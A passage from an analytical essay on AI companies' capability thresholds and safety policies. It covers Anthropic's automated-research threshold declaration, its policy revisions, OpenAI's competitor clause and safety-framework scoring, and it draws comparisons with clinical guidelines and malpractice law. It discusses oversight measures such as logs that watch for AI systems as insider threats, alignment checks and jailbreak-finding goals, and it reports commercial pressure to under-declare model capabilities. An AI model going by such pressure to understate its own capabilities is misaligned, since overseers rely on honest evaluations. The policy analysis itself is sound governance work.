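But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that METR was not allowed to share forecasts of how future models would perform. The policy doesn't specify how likely or how soon a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" it.

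Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares in the United States can be liable to investors for misleading them about important risks, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose in the filing that it had crossed the threshold, whether or not it planned to change anything else. Someone who read only the system card would have learned that the new model was below the threshold and that Anthropic planned to publish more on acceleration soon. They would not have learned that the company was about to declare the threshold met.

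### What the crossing required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its policy lists what the company plans to do at this point:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including insiders and the AI systems themselves
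- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward program combined
- report on this work in its Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one independent outside party

These are substantial projects, and finishing them would make a company safer. But according to a footnote, the list summarizes commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents and doesn't indicate any additional plans, so Anthropic may have intended to do this work anyway. The more demanding standards are among the industry recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One of them is a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe.

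The policy's closest equivalent to an automatic stop depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk and that Anthropic is falling short of their standard. Clear evidence about what competitors will soon build is hard to get, especially when the leading companies are so closely matched.

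The policy is also unclear about when a full outside review is mandatory. It requires one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the risk. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". But in November Anthropic declared the threshold met without identifying any existing model that crossed it. Read literally, the policy could allow Anthropic to meet the threshold without yet triggering the review requirement. Anthropic may not intend that reading, since it separately plans outside review at this threshold, and METR had already reviewed the August report's section on automated research. The policy should still make clear which rules apply when Anthropic declares the threshold met based on what it expects rather than on an existing model.

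Anthropic argues against an automatic stop because the risk depends on the whole industry. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead supports coordinated pacing and proposes that the company publish how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. This would address part of the problem with METR's assessment, though the public would still depend on the evaluators' judgment about anything kept confidential.

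### Did the threshold inform a decision?

Anthropic did best at checking its judgment afterwards. It gave METR the private report, let METR publish its disagreement, and admitted to investors that it had missed an earlier acceleration. A company that wanted only a favorable document could have avoided all three. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The timing of the definition is less reassuring. In April, Anthropic had already revised how it applied the threshold, and the July definition took effect one week before the date the August report covered. Nothing public indicates that the previous wording would have produced a different answer, and the reason for the change makes sense on its own. But the company's estimate was close to the threshold, so a small change in wording could matter. Outsiders can't tell what staff knew about the numbers when they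 wrote the new definition.

Anthropic also had room to choose how to resolve the ambiguity. In August it thought a factor above 2 was plausible but concluded that it was below the threshold. In November it concluded that it had met the threshold because it expected to exceed that factor. The evidence had changed somewhat by then. Mowshowitz traces the rise in public estimates from at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card, then to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. Anthropic's belief that its August estimate was probably too high also supports its August conclusion. Still, the policy would have let the company declare an expected doubling in August, and the filing doesn't explain why it changed its mind.

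Some outside readers concluded before Anthropic did that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, wrote on November 6 that it appeared to have been crossed. Discussing the August report, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He wanted companies to honor their thresholds even when they thought a particular crossing should not count. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it was uncertain and judged its newest model to be below the threshold. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but the declaration committed it to little, so this is a weak test of whether it would honor a threshold when doing so required a real sacrifice.

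There is no public sign that the answer changed what Anthropic did. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly in August. When it declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications". Three weeks later it announced a training delay, which Amodei attributed to security and alignment. He did not cite the crossing, but it may have influenced him, since the policy also calls for more work on both at this threshold.

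The dispute over 1.97 and 2 mattered even less to decisions inside the company. METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and no known release, training run or safeguard depended on whether the estimate was above or below 2. If a precaution is worth taking at a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, it was already worth taking in August, when Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in a private report.

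People outside Anthropic changed their views when they learned that the pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues had been forecasting when a company would prefer automated researchers to the best human ones. After METR's assessment, they all moved the likely date to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Even the most bullish of them had previously seen only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Newer models and METR's analysis contributed to the revision, so the August report might not have been enough to cause it. But the private version already contained the figures behind the 1.97, and publishing an estimate of "about 2" then would have given forecasters and legislators nearly three more months to consider it.

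## What happens when a company rewrites its thresholds?

Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The revisions included a July change to the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can therefore revise a threshold that would block a release instead of overriding it.

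### How a threshold gives way

The most direct way to change a threshold is to amend the text, and Anthropic's changelog records several examples. In October 2024, the company decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. That is plausible, but the change narrowed the standard just before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed it.

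The threshold for novel biological weapons also changed at an awkward time. In February 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. In April Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview met the threshold if those words were read very literally. It revised the threshold on May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and by September the company was asking whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. Staff had already read the threshold roughly this way in April, so the revision may only have clarified what they meant. But someone who applied the February wording to Mythos 5 could have reached the opposite conclusion.

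A company can also write an exception into its policy based on what competitors do. Anthropic's first version had a narrow one, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader exception in the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Such an exception keeps a careful company from falling behind for no benefit, but the company that wants to use it also judges whether its rival's safeguards are good enough.

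The third way is to change what counts as risk. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses compared with a world without such models, whereas marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond that of models people can already use. In the earlier example, a model that raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 3% adds 400 expected deaths a year. If a rival's model has already raised the chance to 2.8%, the new model adds only 40.

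Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, because an attacker could use the other one, yet the two models together add 400 expected deaths a year. If only one company withdraws its model, nothing improves. Marginal risk is the right measure for predicting what one company would achieve by holding back, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

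The argument is weaker for a company in the lead, because no rival yet offers the same capabilities. If its rivals will catch up in three months, releasing now adds about 100 expected deaths. The company can lower that estimate by predicting that they will catch up sooner, and outsiders will find the prediction hard to check.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that language and divided the old requirements into what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry.

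| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | No general promise to stop |
| Existing protections against basic weapons | Required | Kept |
| Security against state-backed thieves at higher thresholds | A requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own | Anthropic follows its own plans, and promises more only if it has a clear lead or competitors do more |
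| Main public documents | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

The row on competitors shows a change in Anthropic's default safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do or if it is clearly ahead. Uncertainty about competitors therefore now leaves the weaker safeguards in place, where it used to leave the strong ones.

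Version 3.0 also adds a promise that if a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

The policy permits marginal-risk arguments, with conditions. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole imposes a high absolute risk, and partly relies on marginal risk to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old competitor clause required a similar acknowledgment, but under the new policy Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a rival to cross a threshold first.

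The Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and may change. One goal, which is also on the list for the AI research threshold, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though it had had only "moderate confidence" of success. So a nonbinding goal can lead a company to do real work on time, at least when the company believes it can succeed.

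### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

The reason stated in the policy is a collective action problem, as in the example of two equally dangerous models. Anthropic also blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that no company could meet alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

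Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea with METR and led the rewrite at Anthropic, admitted that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done little for the public. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

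Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so he had some interest in making the old policy look harmful. But he also admitted that his employer's safety findings had been under commercial pressure, something companies rarely volunteer. Outsiders can't verify his view that the findings remained sound.

He contrasted protection against jailbreaks with security against the strongest state-backed hackers. The first was ambitious but achievable, and the policy led many departments to cooperate on it. The second would have required a pause, possibly of years, and Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Preparing for that standard meant either betting on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improving security step by step and hoping the deadline wouldn't arrive. A requirement that nobody expects to meet does little to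 organize work, and it gives staff a reason to hope for low test results.

Karnofsky also argued against waiting to change the policy until it blocked a model. A company that drops a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient shows its competitors that such rules aren't binding. This is a good argument for revising early, but it doesn't settle whether the new rules had to be weaker.

### Was it a promise?

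Many people outside Anthropic had understood the old policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

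The dispute is partly semantic, since the old policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it and had a competitor clause. But the company benefited from the impression that it had made a firm promise. Habryka thinks this impression made working at Anthropic more socially acceptable and led critics to leave employees alone. If so, Anthropic got some of the benefit of a binding commitment without accepting its constraints.

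Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should pause just to comply with its old policy. Habryka called the policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted Anthropic held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting early that it would not keep its commitments. But he concluded that the company now had only statements of intent, and that outsiders must decide whether to trust its leaders' judgment.

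Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defended the change. He said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still have "some heft", especially the ones on transparency. Habryka objected that a company can't test different firm commitments to find out which work best, because a commitment it is still testing isn't firm.

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and add other measures.

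They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and Anthropic won't get the same reaction by publishing a report that says the risk is too high while defending the release. They were less worried than others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional. Those are reasonable grounds for worrying less about the rewrite, but they also imply that the old promise protected the public less than it appeared to.

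The comparison also omits some intermediate options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve models above a certain capability. Neither would depend on what competitors do or force the company to stop for years.

Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The holds Anthropic announced in November 2026 come closer to that than anything before them. No specific clause of the policy appears to have required them. Since April, however, the policy had included a reminder that the company may pause in other cases, and under the July version it would "strongly consider" doing so. In the essay announcing the holds, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though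 he wanted it to slow down. So Anthropic was willing to hold back some work without the old promise, but outsiders had no rule for predicting the delay and have none to cite if they object to Anthropic ending it early.

### OpenAI's revision of 2025

OpenAI loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic did, and with less argument. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework, so a model's persuasive ability could no longer cross a threshold. The company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological risks, which the 2023 version had tracked along with chemical and biological ones, became a topic for research. Anthropic's version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the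 change in the policy.

Under its published criteria, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with older technology, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria keep attention on a few serious dangers. But because a risk must be measurable, a danger that OpenAI can't yet test for gets no threshold, even if it is severe.

The revision also added a competitor clause. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

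The public acknowledgment is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, another such model may add very little risk, as the example of two companies showed. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be "more protective" and still be weak. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its standard to just above the least careful competitor's.

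In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that the framework requests evaluations for a small minority of the risks in a list of 24 categories and demands none. It also allows the CEO to reject the safety advisers' recommendations and release models with more dangerous abilities.

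This is a correct reading of the text, but the standard is so strict that probably no voluntary policy could meet it. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is just a PDF file, which is equally true of Anthropic's. They also conclude that it "encourages" the release of models with a Medium capability for severe harm, because OpenAI dropped that level from its framework. OpenAI said it did so because the Low and Medium levels had played no part in its work. The framework requires nothing extra below High, so it permits such releases, but that is weaker than encouraging them. The method is better at showing where the company has left itself discretion than at predicting how the company will use it. In 2026, OpenAI did apply the Critical threshold from this framework to GPT-6 Astra.

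This looseness is common at other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. The scores cover only written policies, so a company with a low score could still behave well.

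Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish change logs with reasons, because without them outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic publishes both the changes and the reasons, and its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. This makes Anthropic's revisions easier to find than other companies', but it may also make Anthropic look less steady than companies that explain less.

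### What should a crossing cost?

Karnofsky's admission points to a trade-off that no wording can remove. Suppose that declaring a crossing costs a company *K*, and that failing to declare a real one costs it *B* on average, through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. If the company considered only its own interests, it would declare a crossing once the probability of one exceeded

*K*/*B*.

Suppose *B* is $200 million. If a crossing requires only new filters that cost $10 million, the company will declare it once its probability reaches 5%. If it requires a pause that costs $150 million, the company will wait until the probability reaches 75%. If the pause costs more than $200 million, no evidence will persuade the company to declare a crossing. Honest staff can resist this pressure, but it grows with the cost of the response, and the most dangerous abilities usually require the most expensive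 responses. Ambiguous tests make the pressure harder to resist because they let people reach the convenient answer without lying.

Lowering *K* makes it easier for a company to report a frank finding, but the finding then has less effect on what the company does. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model at the top AI research threshold would have required security that the company didn't believe it could provide. Under the new policy, Anthropic declared in November 2026 that the threshold had been met, although it was unsure about its newest model, and the declaration committed it to little that it hadn't already planned. This fits Karnofsky's theory, but a single case can't confirm it, particularly since Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank with investors.

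The basic weapons threshold shows that a middle course is possible. Its safeguards were a significant burden, but light enough that Anthropic applied them while still in doubt. A company could try the same at higher thresholds by requiring several smaller steps, such as limits on internal use or a short delay, instead of one that would stop it for years. This works only if the smaller steps substantially reduce the risk. If only a long pause would do that, the smaller steps are easier to carry out but leave most of the danger in place.

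A company can also raise *B* by making a convenient finding harder to get away with. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it reduced internal scrutiny. Until then, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the full report. Anthropic now guarantees it to only 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Its reasons were the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence.

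## What do clinical guidelines show about rules that guide and rules that shield?

A clinical guideline is a recommendation, usually from a professional or public body, on how to care for patients in a particular situation. Researchers have measured whether some guidelines improve doctors' decisions and how much they protect doctors whose patients sue.

### The Ottawa ankle rules

Only about 15% of people who come to an emergency department with an injured ankle have a clinically significant fracture, according to Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, yet doctors almost always ordered X-rays. The Ottawa ankle rules are a short checklist that lets doctors skip many of these X-rays. A patient needs an ankle X-ray only if they have pain near the malleoli (the bony bumps on either side of the ankle) and either feel tenderness when the doctor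 presses certain parts of the bone or could not put weight on the foot both right after the injury and in the emergency department.

The emergency physician Ian Stiell and colleagues derived the rules from a study of 750 adults at two Ottawa hospitals, published in 1992. They recorded 32 clinical findings for each patient, compared these with the X-rays, and found a combination that identified all 70 significant ankle fractures. They then refined the rules on new patients and dropped a criterion based on age. When one hospital began using the rules, its ankle X-rays fell by 28%, while ankle X-rays at a comparison hospital rose by 2%.

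In Yazdani and colleagues' study of 200 patients, the Ottawa ankle rules caught all 37 fractures and cleared 66 (40.5%) of the patients who had none, so following the rules would have spared a third of all the patients an X-ray. But only 37 of the 134 people the rules flagged (28%) had a fracture. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes the rules as a tool for excluding fractures. Patients who are flagged get an X-ray, which shows whether they have one.

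A rule that misses 8% of fractures would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 37 in a test this small, so confidence in the Ottawa ankle rules comes from repeated tests in other hospitals and countries. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2013) tested the rules in China and called their sensitivity (the share of fractures they catch) "nearly perfect" in *Clinical Value of the Ottawa Ankle Rules for Diagnosis of Fractures*.

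Suppose the rules catch 98% of fractures and clear 40% of unbroken ankles. If 15% of patients have a fracture, a patient they clear has less than a 1% chance of having one. That is low enough to send someone home, especially since a patient with a missed fracture will probably still be in pain a week later and come back.

The rules are therefore a decision aid, and they became one under favorable conditions. Ankle injuries are common, an X-ray soon shows whether the checklist was right, and researchers who hadn't helped write the rules could test them on their own patients. Doctors can also order an X-ray for a patient who passes the checklist. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2020) examined what made clinicians at an Australian hospital more likely to do so in *Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury*.

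### Newborns on either side of 1,500 grams

A cutoff can also lead doctors to treat nearly identical patients differently. Doctors classify a baby who weighs less than 1,500 grams at birth as having very low birth weight, and many hospitals use that category to decide how intensively to treat. The danger does not jump at 1,500 grams, so babies of 1,490 and 1,510 grams should do about equally well if they get the same care.

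Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, used this fact to measure what the extra care achieves. They compared US babies born just below the cutoff with babies born just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Mortality in the first year was about one percentage point lower just below the cutoff than the 5.5% just above it, even though the smaller babies should have been slightly more likely to die. Hospitals spent about $4,000 more on each baby just below the cutoff, on top of an average of about $40,000. Almond and colleagues estimated that saving one life cost around $550,000.

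If the cutoff were in the right place, extra care for babies at that weight would be worth about what it costs. US agencies typically value a life saved at several million dollars, so by these numbers, hospitals should have given the extra care to many heavier babies too.

Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, argued that the result came from rounding in the recorded weights. Hospitals with cheap scales record rounder weights, and these hospitals tend to serve poorer families, whose babies are less healthy on average. Babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams or at 53 ounces (1,503 grams) count as above the cutoff. The group just above the cutoff therefore contains too many sick babies, which makes treatment appear to have helped the group just below.

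To check this, Barreca and colleagues applied the same method to every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, though most of these weights have no special medical meaning. With a narrow comparison group, all 84 of their estimates showed lower mortality below the cutoff. When they dropped the babies with rounded weights, the effect at 1,500 grams fell to almost zero.

Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, replied that their estimates shrank but remained large when they left out the babies nearest the cutoff. In low-quality hospitals, where they found most of the benefit, leaving these babies out made little difference. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013), in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, used the same cutoff in Chile and Norway, and found that babies who received the extra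 care were less likely to die and later got higher test scores. Both countries use the metric system, so the cluster at 53 ounces is unlikely to explain these results, though rounding to 1,500 grams might still affect them. The extra care probably saves some lives, but the original US estimate is too unreliable to show how many, or where the cutoff should be.

Economists with records of millions of births could not agree on whether this cutoff did any good. Their dispute also shows how measurement errors can cluster at a threshold and skew toward one side. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored just above Anthropic's threshold on a virology task, but nobody had a large group of similar models to check whether such a small difference meant anything.

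### Guidelines as evidence in court

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly the care that a competent doctor would have given. *The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Mackey and Liang, 2011) explains that the doctor can cite a guideline as a defense, and the patient can cite it to show that the doctor ignored accepted practice.

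In malpractice suits in the early 1990s, patients seem to have used guidelines more than doctors did. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 claims opened at two US insurers between 1990 and 1992. Guidelines played a part in only 17 of them, against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's favor in four. The 578 malpractice attorneys who answered the study's survey reported that once a suit had begun, guidelines counted against the doctor in 54% of cases and for the doctor in about 23%.

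Those figures understate the protection. Attorneys also reported that a guideline that seemed to favor the doctor could persuade them not to sue, and unfiled suits don't appear in an insurer's records. A guideline can therefore shield doctors well even if plaintiffs use it against them in most of the visible court cases. The 17 claims are also too few to support a precise ratio.

### Safe harbors

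Some US states used "safe harbor" laws to try to strengthen the legal protection that guidelines give doctors. These laws protect doctors from liability if they followed an approved guideline. Supporters hoped doctors would then follow good guidelines more often and order fewer needless tests.

Maine ran the best-known experiment, described in *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. From the early 1990s, doctors in four specialties could opt in and use any of 22 guidelines as a malpractice defense. The guidelines covered perhaps 3% to 4% of medical practice in the state. After five years, insurers had reported only one claim in which a doctor used the defense.

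The project's effect on care was also small. Participating obstetricians improved more than comparison groups at following a guideline on fetal distress, but not the other guidelines. They also became better at documenting that they had followed the guidelines. Only one doctor in five reported changing their practice, and many said they already did what the guidelines recommended. The evaluators did not measure whether mothers or babies did better. Better records help a doctor in court whether or not care has improved, so they are weak evidence that patients benefited.

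In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed closed malpractice claims in Oregon and judged how each would have ended under a safe harbor law. The result would have shifted in the doctor's favor in only 1% of 266 claims from 2002 to 2009. Mello and Kachalia, who describe a sample of 907 claims from the same project, put the share below 1%. They say it was so small because guidelines existed for only about 15% of the clinical situations in dispute, and because doctors who had followed one usually won anyway.

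The Oregon study found that doctors had followed the relevant guideline in only half the cases where one applied. If they had followed it every time, patients might have avoided harm in about 4.5% of the claims, for example by getting medicine to prevent blood clots. That is several times the share of claims that the legal protection would have helped doctors win. The study can't show that a safe harbor would lead doctors to follow guidelines more often, and Maine provides little evidence that it would.

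Mello and Kachalia also mention a predicted side effect. A professional society that knows its guideline will protect its members in court has a reason to "water down" the guideline so that they can meet it easily. The experiments were too small to show whether this would happen, but Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic.

### How much care is defensive?

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is hard to measure because researchers need to compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. The US military provided such a comparison because active-duty service members treated at military hospitals could not sue over negligent care. Their family members treated at the same hospitals could sue, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

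Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups using the closure of military hospitals, which moved patients from one setting to the other. They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests.

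Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and their study could have missed some harm. Still, the evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits makes doctors do some things that don't noticeably help patients. About 95% of the spending continued without that fear, so a doctor's interest in self-protection can coexist with care that is mostly about the patient.

The study also shows that self-protection pushes doctors toward more testing. They are rarely sued for a needless scan but might be for a missed diagnosis. Managers at an AI company face stronger pressure in the other direction, because caution can delay a product.

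### What a doctor must do to depart from a guideline

A doctor may depart from a guideline that doesn't suit the patient, and good practice is to record the reason in the patient's notes. The Ottawa rules, for instance, rely on the patient feeling pain, so a doctor might X-ray someone with numb feet who reports no tenderness. Other patients may have a second illness, or may prefer another treatment after hearing the risks. The note helps whoever treats the patient next. It also gives a court an explanation that the doctor wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

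US law on this question is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first Restatement of the law on medical malpractice. Courts often follow Restatements but don't have to. Under this one, customary practice informs the court's view of reasonable care but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) describe the Restatement as an opportunity to bring evidence-based medicine into the law, but they expect many courts to keep relying heavily on what doctors usually do.

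Under the Restatement, evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline may be enough for a jury to find that the care was acceptable, although the patient can still rebut it. Departing from a guideline is not enough by itself to prove negligence.

Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A US task force recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk, while the American Cancer Society, in Hall's example, recommends one every year. A doctor discusses the options with a low-risk patient and advises against yearly screening. Twenty months after her last mammogram, the patient learns that she has advanced cancer. The doctor can cite the task force's guideline without hiring an expert to testify about the standard of care. The patient can cite the Cancer Society's guideline,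 but she also needs an expert to testify that the doctor's choice was unacceptable.

Hall, who helped write the Restatement, defends the difference on logical grounds. Patients carry the burden of proof, and there is often more than one acceptable treatment. A doctor can therefore rebut a negligence claim by showing that they followed one of them, but a patient who shows only that the doctor did not follow a particular treatment has not ruled out that the doctor followed another acceptable one.

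Stewart and Peck, two prominent lawyers for patients, object in *A Bridge Too Far* (2025) that the rule gives doctors a shield without giving patients a matching sword. They add that guidelines often conflict, that some of their writers have conflicts of interest, and that the rule would let the medical profession set its own standard. Hall replies that they exaggerate the rule's effect, since patients can still challenge a guideline in court. He also points out that the alternative, an expert chosen and paid by one side, has many of the same faults.

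Hall's logic seems sound for a guideline that independent experts wrote using good evidence, and much weaker for one written to protect its authors. Courts already look for this difference. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a federal appeals court refused to rely on guidelines from professional pathology groups. It found that the groups had moved from disinterested science into "litigation policy to serve their members' own interests". Following a good guideline doesn't guarantee success in court either. Hall cites a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that recommended caution with a blood test for prostate cancer.

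### What carries over to AI thresholds

The Ottawa rules are a good example of how to set a cutoff when missing a real case is much worse than a false alarm. Stiell and colleagues required their checklist to catch nearly every significant fracture and accepted that most people it flagged would not have one. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards before establishing that the model needed them.

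AI companies can't validate a capability threshold the way researchers validated the Ottawa rules. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 2% of dangerous models, a company would have to run it on about 150 models known to be dangerous and catch all of them. Doctors routinely see that many broken ankles and can confirm each one with an X-ray. Companies could come closer with their safeguards, since they can run a filter on thousands of known attacks and count how many get through. That would measure how well the safeguards work, but not which models need them.

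A second difference is that AI companies write their own thresholds and judge their own models against them, while ordinary doctors don't write the guidelines that protect them. The screening guideline in Hall's example came from a task force that bars members with substantial conflicts of interest and bases its recommendations on published evidence, without explicitly considering cost. Meeting a company's own threshold is therefore weaker evidence of reasonable care than following an independent guideline, even if the company acted in good faith. Courts also defer more to professions than to ordinary industries, which could matter for AI companies' legal duties.

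A doctor who departs from a guideline also answers to an identifiable patient. The patient can describe their symptoms, ask for the reason, refuse the treatment, and sue if the doctor's choice was careless. The reason for departing usually concerns that patient, and a mistake mostly harms one person. When an AI company releases a model despite a worrying result, the people at risk may include many who never use it. The company can't ask for their consent, and they may not know that it made an exception. A reason about only the company's circumstances, such as a competitor's release date, would be a much weaker justification than a reason about the patient.

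## What do cutoffs in credit scoring show?

A bank that issues credit cards makes thousands of similar decisions a year, and within about two years it can see which approvals were mistakes. AI companies get no such feedback on their releases. Lending therefore shows how people use a threshold when they have plenty of evidence, and what still goes wrong.

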